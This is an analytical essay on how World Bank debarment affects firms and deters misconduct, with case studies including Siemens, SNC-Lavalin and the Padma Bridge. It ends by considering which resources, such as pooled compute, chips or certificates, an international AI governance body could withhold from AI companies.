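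If the national courts of every country where the Bank works could reopen its decisions, a firm might be debarred in one country and eligible in another. Governments might also use their courts to protect national companies. A single international tribunal outside the Bank would avoid these practical problems. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) includes effective review among the standards for holding international bodies to account, along with transparency, participation and reasoned decisions. The Sanctions Board provides real review of INT's accusations, but no outside body reviews the Board or the rules the Bank gives it to apply.

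## What does debarment cost a firm, and does it deter?

How much debarment costs a firm depends mostly on the share of its business that comes from development banks. A three-year debarment could put a regional road builder out of business but barely affect a multinational's finances.

### A simple cost model

A firm deciding whether to cheat can estimate the expected cost of debarment like this:

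Expected cost = chance of detection × (yearly profit from development-bank work × years excluded + losses elsewhere)

Take two invented firms, each with revenue of $200 million a year and a profit margin of 8 percent. Both face a 10 percent chance of detection and three years of debarment, the starting point in the World Bank's guidelines. Without any losses elsewhere, the costs are:

| | Dependent firm | Diversified firm |
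|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from development-bank work | 60% | 2% |
| Yearly revenue from that work | $120 million | $4 million |
| Yearly profit from that work | $9.6 million | $0.32 million |
| Profit lost over three years | $28.8 million | $0.96 million |
| Expected cost | $2.9 million | $0.1 million |

The firm would weigh this cost against what it could gain. Suppose a small bribe would win it a contract it would otherwise lose, and it would keep the profit even if INT caught it. On average, the dependent firm would gain from bribing only if the contract were worth more than $36 million. The diversified firm would gain on any contract worth more than $1.2 million, and above $12 million even certain detection would not deter it.

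The 10 percent is a guess, because nobody can count the frauds that INT never hears about. The formula also overstates the loss for a firm that quickly finds other customers, and understates it for a builder that borrowed to buy machinery. The builder's loan payments continue after the contracts stop, so it may run out of cash long before it has lost three years' profit.

### What cross-debarment adds

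Suppose the World Bank finances a third of each firm's development-bank work and the other four banks finance the rest. If only the World Bank enforced the debarment, the dependent firm would lose $9.6 million over three years. Cross-debarment would triple that loss to $28.8 million. It would also triple the diversified firm's loss, but only from $0.32 million to $0.96 million.

A 12-month World Bank debarment is too short for the other banks to enforce and would cost the dependent firm $3.2 million. A 13-month debarment at all five banks would cost it $10.4 million, so a firm negotiating a settlement has good reason to push for the shorter term.

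When the World Bank's managers proposed cross-debarment in 2010, they acknowledged that the extra risk might discourage firms from bidding, but they expected this to affect mainly firms whose practices were already questionable. That seems optimistic, since a dishonest employee or agent can also get an honest firm into trouble. *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (Auriol and Søreide, 2017) quotes a review in which the Asian Development Bank and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, warned that some honest companies consider not bidding for fear of debarment.

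### Losses elsewhere

The World Bank's list of debarred firms is public, so a debarred firm can also lose business that no development bank finances. Some project agreements let a customer end the contract if the firm loses its eligibility for Bank-financed work, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *World Bank Debars India-Based Power Equipment Company* (2025). Mayer Brown adds that lenders and business partners look for debarments when they vet a company, and that a debarment can complicate a merger. Both are law firms that advise companies on such risks, and neither measures how often these consequences occur.

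A national government may also exclude the firm from its own contracts. The World Bank debarred five subsidiaries of SMEC, a large engineering group, for bribery and misrepresentation. Devex then reported that Australia's foreign ministry was expected to add its own sanctions. U.S. officials may consider a Bank debarment when they assess a federal contractor.

Many governments seldom use their powers to debar firms. Auriol and Søreide cite an OECD count in which only two of 427 foreign bribery cases led to debarment. A government may have few suppliers to choose from for a power station or a highway, and excluding one could raise the price.

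The risk of a second exclusion can even help a firm in court. A lower court in Norway found Norconsult, an engineering company, guilty of bribery in Tanzania. On appeal, the judges noted that a conviction could exclude the company from public contracts in Norway on top of its World Bank debarment. They thought the combined consequences would be unreasonable and found the company not criminally liable, although two employees were personally liable.

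INT can also refer its findings to national prosecutors. For a diversified firm, the resulting fines could easily cost more than the debarment.

The damage to a firm's reputation is harder to measure. In November 2025 the World Bank announced that it had debarred Transformers and Rectifiers (India), a maker of power equipment, for at least three years and seven months over payments connected to a Nigerian electricity project. The company's shares fell about 28 percent in two trading days (Talukdar, *Transformers and Rectifiers shares crack 28% in two days*, 2025). Talukdar also attributed the fall to the flat revenue and lower margins the company had just announced (*Transformers and Rectifiers shares tumble 20%*, 2025).

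The rebound is clearer evidence of how debarment affected the share price. On November 14, Business Today (2025) reported that the Bank had taken the company off its list and given it until January 12, 2026 to submit an explanation. The shares rose 10 percent, the most the exchange allowed that day. The quarterly results had not changed, so investors evidently cared about the debarment itself.

Later that month, the company won an order worth about 3.9 billion rupees from a state-owned electricity company in Gujarat, according to *Transformers and Rectifiers shares jump 9% after Rs 390 crore order win* (Raj, 2025). The order was worth nearly as much as Transformers and Rectifiers' revenue for the previous quarter. A big domestic customer was still willing to buy from the company, though the company was off the list by then.

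### Why Siemens paid

Siemens, the German engineering company, settled with the World Bank in July 2009 over corruption in a Bank-financed transport project in Moscow. It agreed to pay $100 million over 15 years to support anti-corruption work (World Bank 2009). The whole group also agreed not to bid on Bank business for two years, ending on December 31, 2010, according to IndustryWeek's *World Bank Bars Siemens' Russian Unit Citing Corruption* (2009). In November 2009, the Bank debarred the Russian subsidiary for four years (World Bank 2009).

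The profit Siemens stood to lose on Bank projects does not explain the size of its payment. A news report, *Siemens To Pay $105 Million For Corruption*, put the company's past revenue from such projects at about €100 million a year. (The sum in the headline is slightly higher than the Bank's figure.) If Siemens earned the same 8 percent margin as the invented firms, its yearly profit from that work was €8 million, or about $11 million at the time. Siemens would have had to lose nine years of Bank work to forgo as much profit as it agreed to pay, and it gave up two years of that work in addition to the payment.

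Siemens probably cared more about losing business elsewhere than about losing World Bank-funded contracts. It sells trains, turbines and hospital equipment to governments, and an unresolved corruption case could have hurt its sales to many of them. It was also already paying far more to national authorities. A&O Shearman lists $450 million in American criminal fines and two German penalties of €395 million and €201 million.

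Transparency International (2009), an anti-corruption group, called the settlement a "stark warning" that companies would face monetary consequences as well as debarment. It also praised Siemens's reforms, including replacing its management and expanding its compliance staff. Because many authorities were pursuing Siemens at once, we cannot tell from this case how much the Bank's threat contributed to these reforms.

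The World Bank's *Siemens Launches US$100 Million Initiative for Anti-Corruption* (2009) explains that Siemens would distribute the $100 million to nonprofit groups through a "Siemens Integrity Initiative". The money was not a fine paid to the Bank or compensation for the Moscow project, and spending it this way brought Siemens some good publicity. In 2012 Alstom, a French engineering company, made a more conventional deal. It agreed to pay $9.5 million in restitution, and the Bank debarred parts of the company for three years.

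### When the threat should deter

Auriol and Søreide work out how the gain from cheating, which the simple cost model treats as fixed, depends on competition. In their model, an official repeatedly buys the same thing from a group of firms. Sometimes competitive bidding would get the best price, but the official can take a bribe and give one firm the contract at a high price. If the bribe is discovered, the firm loses access to public contracts forever.

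A firm stays honest if its future contracts are worth more to it than escaping competition now. With the symbols slightly simplified, debarment deters bribery when:

δ ≥ A ÷ [A + d(2v + (N + 1)w)], where A = N(N + 1) − 2

- δ is how much the firm values next year's profit compared with this year's.
- N is the number of competing firms.
- d is the chance of detection.
- v is the chance that an opportunity for bribery arises in a given year.
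- w is the value of the other public contracts that a debarred firm would lose, relative to those it could win by bribery.

The following invented cases assume a 10 percent chance of detection and an opportunity for bribery every other year on average:

| Competing firms (N) | Other contracts at stake (w) | Minimum δ for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.94 |

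A firm that values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's would stay honest if it had one competitor. With four competitors it would bribe, because it could expect to win fewer contracts honestly and so would have less to lose from debarment. If debarment also meant losing a lot of work from other buyers, the firm would stay honest even with four competitors, which is the theoretical argument for cross-debarment.

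Five bidders is a realistic number for a development project. Auriol and Søreide cite a study of aid-financed infrastructure that found an average of 4.6 bidders for electricity, 5.2 for water and sewerage, and 6.2 for roads. But the model assumes permanent debarment, which the World Bank rarely imposes, so real firms would lose less than the table suggests.

Debarment can also cause harm by leaving fewer bidders, which can raise prices and make it easier for the remaining firms to collude. If a bank debars every member of a cartel, it may have nobody left to hire. Auriol and Søreide suggest debarring only the ringleader or the firm that won the rigged contract. They also worry that cartel members will be less willing to confess to competition authorities, because those authorities can reduce a fine but cannot waive another agency's debarment.

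### What exclusion does to a firm

The best evidence on debarred firms comes from Brazil, which keeps a national list of companies barred from public contracts. In *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement*, Szerman (2022) studied business sites that joined the list between 2014 and 2016. She matched 3,179 of them with similar sites that had never been debarred, based on industry, state, size, pay and record of federal bids, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

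Employment at the debarred sites fell by an average of 47.7 percent relative to the comparison group. The debarred sites were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have no formal employees left, though some of those that emptied may have reopened under a new tax number to escape the debarment. Among sites that stayed open throughout, employment fell by about 16.5 percent, which is probably a better guide to what happens to a firm that survives.

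Szerman attributes most of the damage to lost government business. Debarred firms became 6.1 percentage points less likely to win a federal contract, and job losses were slightly larger at sites that relied more on government work. To isolate the effect on reputation, she followed workers who had left before the debarment. Their earnings fell by about 12 percent afterward, though the estimate is imprecise.

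Workers bore part of the cost, though few of them can have been involved in the misconduct. Those who had worked at a site for at least three years before it was debarred lost about 22 percent of their formal earnings on average, mainly because some no longer had a formal job.

Szerman had no data on loans, but *The Real Costs of Washing Away Corruption*, a study of Brazil's Lava Jato corruption investigation, suggests that credit matters too. Investigated firms cut jobs and had less access to credit, and the damage spread to uninvestigated firms that borrowed from the same banks. These were effects of an investigation, which can frighten lenders even without a debarment.

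The Brazilian results support the cost model's main idea, that exclusion hurts firms through the contracts they lose. The size of the effect may not carry over to the World Bank, because Brazil's list bars a company from contracts with every level of government at home, while a company debarred by the Bank can still work for any government that is willing to hire it and spends its own money.

### Does debarment deter misconduct?

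Deterrence is harder to measure, because there is no record of the bribes that firms decided not to pay. In 2017 Auriol and Søreide found no evidence for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's statement that debarment had "proven to be an effective tool" against corruption. They also reported that the development banks had not tried to measure the impact of their sanctions. There still appears to be no good study of whether the World Bank's debarments deter misconduct.

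The closest evidence comes from a different reform, in November 2003, when the Bank tightened its purchasing rules for new projects. The new rules required more online advertising, closer review when an agency rejected all bids, and audit rights over bidders. Older projects kept the old rules, so for several years the same agencies awarded contracts under both.

Dávid-Barrett, Fazekas and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Corruption in Development Aid*, used this overlap to compare similar contracts. Their data covered 31,701 contracts for goods and works awarded between 2000 and 2008. They measured the share of contracts that attracted only one bidder, a warning sign of corruption but not proof. The reform reduced that share by 3.6 to 4.3 percentage points, from about 22 percent. The drop was larger in countries with weaker governments.

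This is good evidence that donors can make corruption harder. It provides little evidence about the effect of debarment, because the Bank could debar firms under both the old and the new rules.

Counting sanctions does not settle whether debarment deters misconduct, because the total depends on how hard investigators look as well as on how many firms cheat. *Crime and Punishment in Development Banks*, by McLean, Ha and Jung, covers 1,670 firms and individuals that the Bank sanctioned between fiscal 2003 and fiscal 2023. A country whose firms were sanctioned in one year was more likely to have sanctions again the next. This might mean that debarring one firm does little to deter others in the same country, or it could mean that one investigation leads to another.

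McLean and colleagues also found that the Bank imposed longer debarments on firms from more corrupt countries and from countries that gave more contracts to local firms. They interpret the longer debarments partly as a signal to those countries' governments, which the Bank cannot punish directly. But their analysis does not adjust for the seriousness of each offense, so the longer debarments may reflect worse misconduct.

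In *Debarment and collusion in procurement auctions*, Cerrone and colleagues (2021) tested a model of an auction in a laboratory experiment and found that debarment can reduce collusion. This is some evidence against the worry that excluding firms makes collusion easier, but people in a laboratory have far less at stake than a construction company bidding for a road contract.

### Does the misconduct move elsewhere?

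Even if stricter controls work, officials and firms may find a way around them. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas (2018), in *Anti-corruption interventions in development aid*, looked for this after the 2003 reform. In competitive tenders, the average number of bidders rose from 4.5 to 5.0. But agencies also used procedures without open competition more, from 7.3 to 9.6 percent of the total. Within those procedures, the share with a single bidder rose from 67 to 81 percent. The paper concluded that the reform's net effect may have been close to zero.

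The officials in that study changed how they bought things but not who paid for them. No study appears to have followed the later contracts of firms debarred by the World Bank, which would show whether those firms move to other buyers. Szerman's data on government purchases cover only federal contracts, so they cannot show whether Brazilian firms replaced the lost work with private customers.

Borrowers can also turn to other lenders. In 2009 the World Bank debarred seven construction companies for colluding on road contracts in the Philippines. Auriol and Søreide quote the country's president as responding, "We can always find another development bank." Cross-debarment began the following year and made that harder, at least among the five banks that signed.

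### Do debarred firms reform?

The Bank also hopes that conditional release will rehabilitate firms. The number of firms released measures how many satisfied the compliance office, but not whether they behaved better afterward. A firm that did improve might have done so because it changed owners or because prosecutors were watching it. No study appears to compare the later conduct of released firms with that of similar firms that never went through the process.

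Researchers could begin to fill this gap with public records. The Bank publishes its major contract awards and the names of the firms it debars, so a study could follow those firms for several years before and after debarment. It could check whether they returned to Bank-financed work, how often they were the only bidder, and whether any development bank sanctioned them again.

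## Which firms and governments can the Bank not reach?

Debarment shuts a firm out of work that development banks finance, and that is a small part of what governments in poorer countries buy. Kenny (2025), in *The Role of MDB Local Content Rules in Industrial Strategy*, puts public procurement in developing countries at 15 to 22 percent of GDP, which comes to roughly $6 trillion to $8.5 trillion a year. The banks' yearly amounts look like this beside it:

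| | Amount | Share of public procurement in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| All new World Bank commitments, fiscal 2023 | $73 billion | About 1% |
| Contracts under World Bank investment projects, fiscal 2023 | $16.5 billion | 0.2–0.3% |
| Contracts overseen by the World Bank and the African, Asian and Inter-American banks | $55 billion | Under 1% |

The fiscal 2023 amounts come from GAO's *World Bank Procurement* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, and the $55 billion figure comes from Kenny. The percentages are rough because nobody measures public procurement consistently. World Bank researchers found estimates for China ranging from 4 to almost 35 percent of GDP. Even if total public procurement were only half as large as estimated, the Bank's contracts would still be well under 1 percent of it.

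The Bank commits far more money than its borrowers spend on contracts, partly because some loans involve no contracts. Policy lending, for example, gives a government money for its general budget in return for reforms. The government may then spend an equal sum on roads, but the Bank cannot exclude a debarred builder from that work.

Debarment matters much more in very small countries. Where national income is below $5 billion, about the size of Fiji's or Eswatini's economy, Kenny finds that contracts financed by the four banks average about 6.5 percent of national income. If those governments buy as much as developing countries typically do, the banks finance roughly a third of public purchasing. In economies above $100 billion, the banks' contracts average 0.2 percent of national income, so a builder barred from all of them can still compete for nearly all public work.

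### What a debarred firm can keep

A debarred firm can generally finish its existing Bank-financed work, because the Bank's procurement rules stop borrowers from signing new contracts with listed firms but do not make them cancel old ones. When the Bank suspended a subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering group, the group's interim chief executive said that ongoing projects would continue, according to KHL's *SNC Lavalin subsidiary faces World Bank ban*. The rule makes sense, since replacing a contractor halfway through a dam would mostly hurt the borrower. But a firm with several years of orders could spend much of a short debarment finishing them.

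A debarred firm also keeps its other customers unless they decide to drop it. The Bank debarred SNC-Lavalin companies that had worked on some of British Columbia's biggest transport projects (Business in Vancouver, *SNC-Lavalin's B.C. operations on World Bank corruption 10-year blacklist*, 2013), but this did not bar them from working for the province. Other governments could ignore the Bank's list, but Canada's aid agency chose to follow it and announced that firms the Bank had sanctioned for fraud or corruption could not bid on the agency's projects (Global Construction Review, *SNC-Lavalin now banned from Canadian foreign-aid projects*, 2013).

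Debarred firms can also seek contracts financed by other lenders. The New Development Bank's *Multilateral Development Banks Procurement Policy Frameworks* compares ten development banks, only five of which belong to the Cross-Debarment Agreement. The other five don't have to enforce debarments by the agreement's members, though one of them, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, does so voluntarily.

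National lenders may matter more, especially for Chinese firms. *Chinese Contractors and Development Project Quality* (Kenny, Duan and Gehan, 2025) notes that Chinese aid usually comes with Chinese materials and builders. A Chinese contractor that the World Bank debars may therefore still be able to build for the same ministries with Chinese government money.

A firm can also try to carry on under a new name. The Bank's successorship rules cover this, but INT has to find the connection first. That should be easy when a large manufacturer reorganizes, and much harder when a small trader registers a new company in a cousin's name.

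### The officials who take the bribes

Most bribes on Bank-financed projects go to officials, whom the Bank cannot debar. Its Anti-Corruption Guidelines exempt member countries and their officials from sanctions. In 2025 the Bank debarred Hunan Zhongge, a Chinese construction company, for at least four and a half years in a case involving payments to public officials over a flood control contract, according to Willkie's *China-based company accused of engaging in bribery receives four and a half* (2025). Any punishment of the officials was up to China.

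The Bank can send its evidence to the country's prosecutors and, if they do nothing, withhold or cancel the loan. It tried both in Bangladesh.

### The Padma Bridge

The Padma Bridge was to connect southwestern Bangladesh with the capital, Dhaka. The World Bank agreed to lend $1.2 billion for the project, which had a total cost of $2.9 billion according to *WB bans SNC-Lavalin* (2013), a Bangladeshi news report. SNC-Lavalin bid for a contract worth about $50 million to supervise the builders for the government.

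INT came to believe that SNC-Lavalin executives had conspired with senior Bangladeshi officials and private individuals to exchange bribes for that contract. The Bank says it gave its evidence to Bangladesh's prime minister, finance minister and anti-corruption commission in September 2011 and again in April 2012 (World Bank 2012). It also referred the matter to the Canadian police, and prosecutors charged two former SNC-Lavalin executives.

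The Bank offered to go ahead with the bridge on conditions that went far beyond debarring a firm. Bangladesh had to put all suspected officials on leave and set up a special team to investigate them. It had to give a panel of foreign experts, chosen by the Bank, full access to the investigation so they could judge its fairness. The Bank found the government's response unsatisfactory and cancelled the loan on June 29, 2012.

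That September, after Bangladesh moved to meet the Bank's conditions, the Bank agreed to return. The two sides then disagreed over how the investigation was going, and at the end of January 2013 Bangladesh withdrew its request for the money.

The Bank had an easier time with the company. In April 2013 it debarred SNC-Lavalin Inc., which made up more than 60 percent of the group's business, and its affiliates for ten years, the longest debarment the Bank had agreed in a settlement up to then (World Bank, 2013). The settlement also covered misconduct on a rural electricity project in Cambodia. The debarment could end after eight years if the companies met their conditions, and the rest of the group stayed eligible under separate conditions. SNC-Lavalin agreed not to dispute the charge that it had conspired to bribe officials, according to The Malta Independent's *World Bank locks out MIA shareholder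 SNC-Lavalin over Bangladesh bribery scandal* (2013). SNC-Lavalin (2013) said it paid no financial penalty.

The Canadian prosecution collapsed in early 2017. The police had relied largely on INT's tips to obtain the wiretaps disputed in the Wallace case. Ian Nordheimer, a judge in Ontario, threw out the wiretap evidence and described the information behind it as "speculation, gossip and rumour". The prosecutors had little other evidence and presented none, so in February the judge acquitted the three remaining defendants.

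Bangladesh spent more than $3 billion of its own money on the bridge, which opened in June 2022. A Chinese state-owned company built the main bridge.

Sheikh Hasina, who was prime minister throughout, treated the acquittals as proof that the Bank had invented the scandal. Her government had long pointed out that the Bank had paid out none of the loan, and asked how anyone could have stolen from it. She accused Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate who later replaced her as head of government, of lobbying to have the loan cancelled. In her account, the Bank was a powerful lender that had insulted a poor country, and the country then managed well without it.

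The Bank said it had credible evidence from several sources and could not finance a project without assurance that the money would be spent cleanly. Corruption could have occurred before any money was spent, because the Bank's definition includes offering or soliciting a bribe. The acquittals do not fully refute the Bank's position. The court never heard the wiretaps as evidence and did not decide whether there had been a conspiracy, and the Bank needs to show only that misconduct is more likely than not.

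Still, the ruling should have embarrassed the Bank, because a judge found the tips that started the criminal case too weak to justify a wiretap. SNC-Lavalin's settlement is not conclusive, since the company had good reasons to settle even if the charge was false. Settling kept over a third of its business eligible and avoided a fine. Bangladesh's anti-corruption commission closed its own case in 2014 without a prosecution, then reopened it in 2025 after Hasina had fallen from power. Both decisions suited the government of the day, so neither is strong evidence of what happened.

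Whatever the truth about the bribes, the Bank had far more power over the Canadian company than over the Bangladeshi government. The company stayed debarred until April 2021, four years after the trial ended in acquittals. Only Bangladesh's own government could remove or prosecute its officials, and the threat to cancel the loan did not lead to an investigation that satisfied the Bank. Bangladesh gave up a very cheap loan, but it was rich enough to build the bridge without it. A country the size of Fiji could hardly have paid for such a bridge itself.

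The break was also limited to one project. The Bank continued to lend to Bangladesh, and *World Bank Enables Corruption in Bangladesh* (Chowdhury, 2026) criticizes the Bank for advancing a $350 million energy loan despite documented energy-sector corruption.

### Does state ownership protect a firm?

A state-owned company that bids for contracts does not share its government's exemption. In May 2026 the World Bank (2026) debarred China National Technical Import & Export Corporation (CNTIC), an engineering and trading company owned by the Chinese state, for at least 18 months. The case involved fraud affecting three projects, including one to modernize Pakistan's electricity grid. The term is half the Bank's three-year starting point, but GenKey, a private Dutch company, also got 18 months, so the shorter term is weak evidence of special treatment. CNTIC's debarment is also long enough for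 the other four banks to enforce.

Besides CNTIC, the Bank debarred China Railway Construction Corporation, one of China's biggest state-owned builders, for nine months over a highway project in Georgia (Jaeger, *World Bank debars China Railway Construction, two subsidiaries*). *Why World Bank blacklisted CCECC, 5 other Chinese firms* (Famuyiwa, 2019) reported that another state-owned builder, China Civil Engineering Construction Corporation, was on the Bank's debarment list in August 2019.

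By 2025 China Civil Engineering was among the five Chinese firms, all state-owned, that won the most World Bank construction work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Another of the five, China Communications Construction Company, had been ineligible until January 2017 over a roads project in the Philippines. So debarment did not permanently damage either company's business with the Bank.

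The Bank doesn't appear to avoid Chinese firms in general, either. The Congressional Research Service counts 381 Chinese companies and individuals among the more than 1,460 on the Bank's list, or 26 percent. This figure overstates their share of the cases, because the list includes each affiliate separately. According to World Bank data, 87 of the 850 respondents that the Bank sanctioned between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2025 were Chinese, or about 10 percent. Neither count separates state-owned firms from private ones, and we don't know how often each kind cheats, so we can't tell whether the Bank is lenient with either.

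The Bank is a trivial customer for the Chinese construction industry as a whole, though an individual Chinese company may have more to lose. Kenny and colleagues calculate that, in data starting in 2001, Chinese firms won 23.3 percent by value of the World Bank-financed contracts that went to suppliers from outside the borrowing country. Italy came second with 6.3 percent. But this work brings Chinese firms only about $1.4 billion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Is China Unfairly (Dis)Favored at the World Bank?*, while China accounts for about 31 percent of the world's construction spending.

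A few companies win a lot of Bank-financed work, which gives their managers a strong reason to avoid debarment. CGCOC, a state-owned group in Beijing, won $560 million of this work in fiscal 2024, more than any other supplier, according to Devex's *The World Bank's top 10 contractors in 2024*.

A state that owns several companies has less reason to worry about debarment, because if one is debarred, another can take the contract. Applied literally, the Bank's rule on affiliates would cover every company the Chinese government owns whenever one of them cheated. That would punish hundreds of companies that had nothing to do with the fraud. The Bank evidently doesn't apply the rule that way, since some Chinese state firms win contracts while others are debarred. But this narrower approach leaves the government with little to lose when one of its companies is caught.

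State ownership can also help a company outlast its sanction. In June 2025 the Bank released a state-owned highway company that had been under sanction for more than a decade. According to Mayer Brown, the company had overhauled its compliance program to match national standards and international guidance. A private road builder that depended on development banks might have gone bankrupt in that time. Government backing probably made it easier for the highway company to wait, which weakens the threat of sanctions. Yet the company eventually reformed to the Bank's satisfaction, so a company can still want to regain eligibility when it doesn't urgently need the money. Both effects are inferred from a single unnamed company, so the evidence for them is weak.

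The Bank's influence over firms inside China will soon shrink for a different reason. The Bank plans to end its lending to the country by 2031 (Hashim, 2026, *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031*). Several of the Chinese firms it debarred in fiscal 2025 had worked on projects in China. Once the Bank finances no new projects there, debarment will have little effect on a provincial builder that never works abroad, unless the Asian Development Bank is still lending in China and enforces it.

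### Did states accept the system because it is narrow?

The system might not exist without these gaps. Governments may let an international body punish companies because it leaves the governments themselves alone. The Bank decides only who can be paid from its own loans, so a government can accept a debarment without admitting that an outside body has authority over its territory.

China's behavior fits this argument. It has more firms and individuals on the list than any other country, yet it joined the EBRD in 2016, when that bank was already enforcing the others' debarments. According to Hashim, China is also the fifth-largest donor to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, with $1.5 billion in the latest round. And it holds the largest share of votes, 26.4 percent, at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which chooses to follow the five banks' debarments.

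The Bank can sanction firms for only five kinds of misconduct, and this limit probably helps as well. GAO describes a Bank-financed project to lay an undersea cable in the Pacific, for which Huawei Marine, a Chinese company, had the leading bid. The US government had put the company on a trade blacklist as a security risk, but that is not one of the five sanctionable practices. Micronesia cancelled the purchase in 2021, and the Bank did not have to rule on the company. If the Bank could debar firms for threatening a member's security, China and the United States would each want to use the power against the other's companies, and at least one of them would probably reject the results.

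But money explains much of the same behavior. Borrowers put up with the Bank's rules because they want its loans, and Chinese firms win more cross-border work, by value, than any other country's, so China would have a lot to lose by fighting the system. The Bank has expanded its reach over firms several times, including through cross-debarment in 2010 and new successorship rules in 2023, without driving its members away. If the system held together because its reach was narrow in general, some of those changes should have caused more trouble.

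The argument is more convincing if it is limited to officials. Bangladesh, like every borrower, had agreed to rules that let the Bank sanction companies. The dispute began when the Bank asked it to suspend its own officials and let foreigners assess the investigation. Padma is a single case with bitter domestic politics, and other governments might have complied. But it suggests that states will accept a good deal of outside power over contractors, including their own, and much less over the officials who hire them.

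## What could an international AI body withhold from a company?

The World Bank can exclude a contractor because it controls money that the contractor wants. No international body has similar control over anything AI companies need, and none has the power to sanction an AI company. The United Nations General Assembly established two standing bodies on AI in August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their tasks as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries.

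In late 2026 governments were still discussing whether to create a stronger international body. Singapore's foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause in AI development, but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general asked member states to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). If governments create such a body, it will need something to withhold from a company that ignores its standards.

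### Proposals that mostly address states

Most ideas about what an AI body could control date from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four institutions, two of which would have something to withhold. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and might monitor compliance, for example by auditing developers and issuing certificates or licenses. It might also control inputs such as data, models and the computing power used to train and run them. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would develop advanced models or arrange access to them, mainly for societies that would otherwise go without.

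The paper treats control of inputs only as something to explore later, if dangerous systems come within reach of many more people. It also suggests, more speculatively, that a share in jointly developed AI could persuade countries to join. That incentive applies more to governments deciding whether to take part than to companies deciding whether to obey. Five of the paper's 11 authors had ties to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such a body would oversee.

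*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than firms, leaving governments to regulate their own companies. Participating states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. The organization would not have to inspect every developer, but a careful company in an uncertified country would lose its export markets along with its careless neighbors. A careless company would avoid these penalties as long as its government stayed certified.

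Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would use their hold over the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting these rules, so here too the threat is against countries rather than companies.

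Plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together, differ greatly in how much they would control. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would have made one joint laboratory the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced systems, so a company shut out of it would have had to give up frontier work. When the European Commission announced its plan for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, its president also compared it to CERN, but the plan was only to build large computing centers that companies and researchers could share. A company excluded from one of those centers would lose one of several suppliers of computing time.

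The treaty drafts are stricter but also work through governments. In late 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement that would ban very large training runs and require owners of large groups of chips to keep them at monitored sites. Each government would have to impose these limits on its own companies. Singapore's 2026 proposal is for a framework convention, a kind of treaty that usually sets general duties and leaves details to later agreements.

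None of these proposals appears to use World Bank debarment as its model. Ho and colleagues cite international bodies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and anti-money laundering as precedents for their governance organization. Those bodies deal mainly with states, which may be why the AI proposals do too. The Bank can sanction firms through a series of consents, the last of which a firm gives when it bids. An AI body could do the same only if it offered something companies apply for.

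### Six things a body might control

| Resource | Who controls it now | Who would have to give up some control |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | Cloud companies, AI developers and some governments | Governments, by contributing machines or money |
| A joint laboratory's models | Nobody, because no such laboratory exists | Member states, and perhaps existing developers |
| Advanced chips | Chip companies, within limits set by export controls | The few governments that control exports |
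| Safety certificates | National regulators, where they require approval at all | Those regulators, by requiring the body's certificate |
| Threat and incident information | Developers, security firms and government agencies | All of them, by reporting to the body |
| Public contracts | Each government | Each government, by agreeing to a common exclusion list |

**Pooled compute** would be the easiest of these to deny to one company without hurting others. Europe's public supercomputers show how it might work. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, buys them jointly with the host countries and offers time on them through open calls. Applicants generally have to be established in an EU country or in one that takes part in certain EU programs. Those whose projects are chosen get a set amount of time.

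A body that ran such a system could refuse a company's next application and give the computing time to someone else. Like a debarred builder, the company could finish the work it had already started. The body could also require applicants to grant it audit rights in return for access, as the World Bank does with bidders. But EuroHPC's terms are mostly eligibility rules, which exclude a company in California because of its location, whatever its conduct. To withhold access as a penalty, the operator would also need a list of offenses, investigators and someone to decide cases.

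**A joint laboratory's models** would be almost as easy to withhold if the laboratory ran them on its own computers, because it could close the company's account. If it let users download the models, it could not take them back. Closing an account would also affect the company's customers, such as a hospital using software that the company had built on the laboratory's model. An international body would most want to discipline frontier developers, but they have their own models, and the collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe would mainly serve people who lack access to advanced AI.

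**Advanced chips** matter more to a frontier developer, and governments already withhold them. Ho and colleagues note that by 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales to China of certain AI chips and the equipment for making them. Export controls can also target individual companies. Huawei Marine, which bid for the Pacific cable project, was on an American trade blacklist. An AI body could use these existing controls to deny chips to a particular developer, but it would have to persuade a few governments, above all the American one, to follow its decisions about whom to blacklist. Those governments see export controls as a matter of national security.

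A ban on new chips would also leave the company with the chips it already owned, and it could rent more from a cloud provider unless the ban covered renting. Its need for chips might shrink too, since Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. Extending the ban to cloud providers would make it more effective, but cutting off a provider for serving a banned developer would hurt the provider's other customers, most of whom would have nothing to do with frontier AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem when they warn of "significant tradeoffs" in controlling inputs that have so many ordinary uses.

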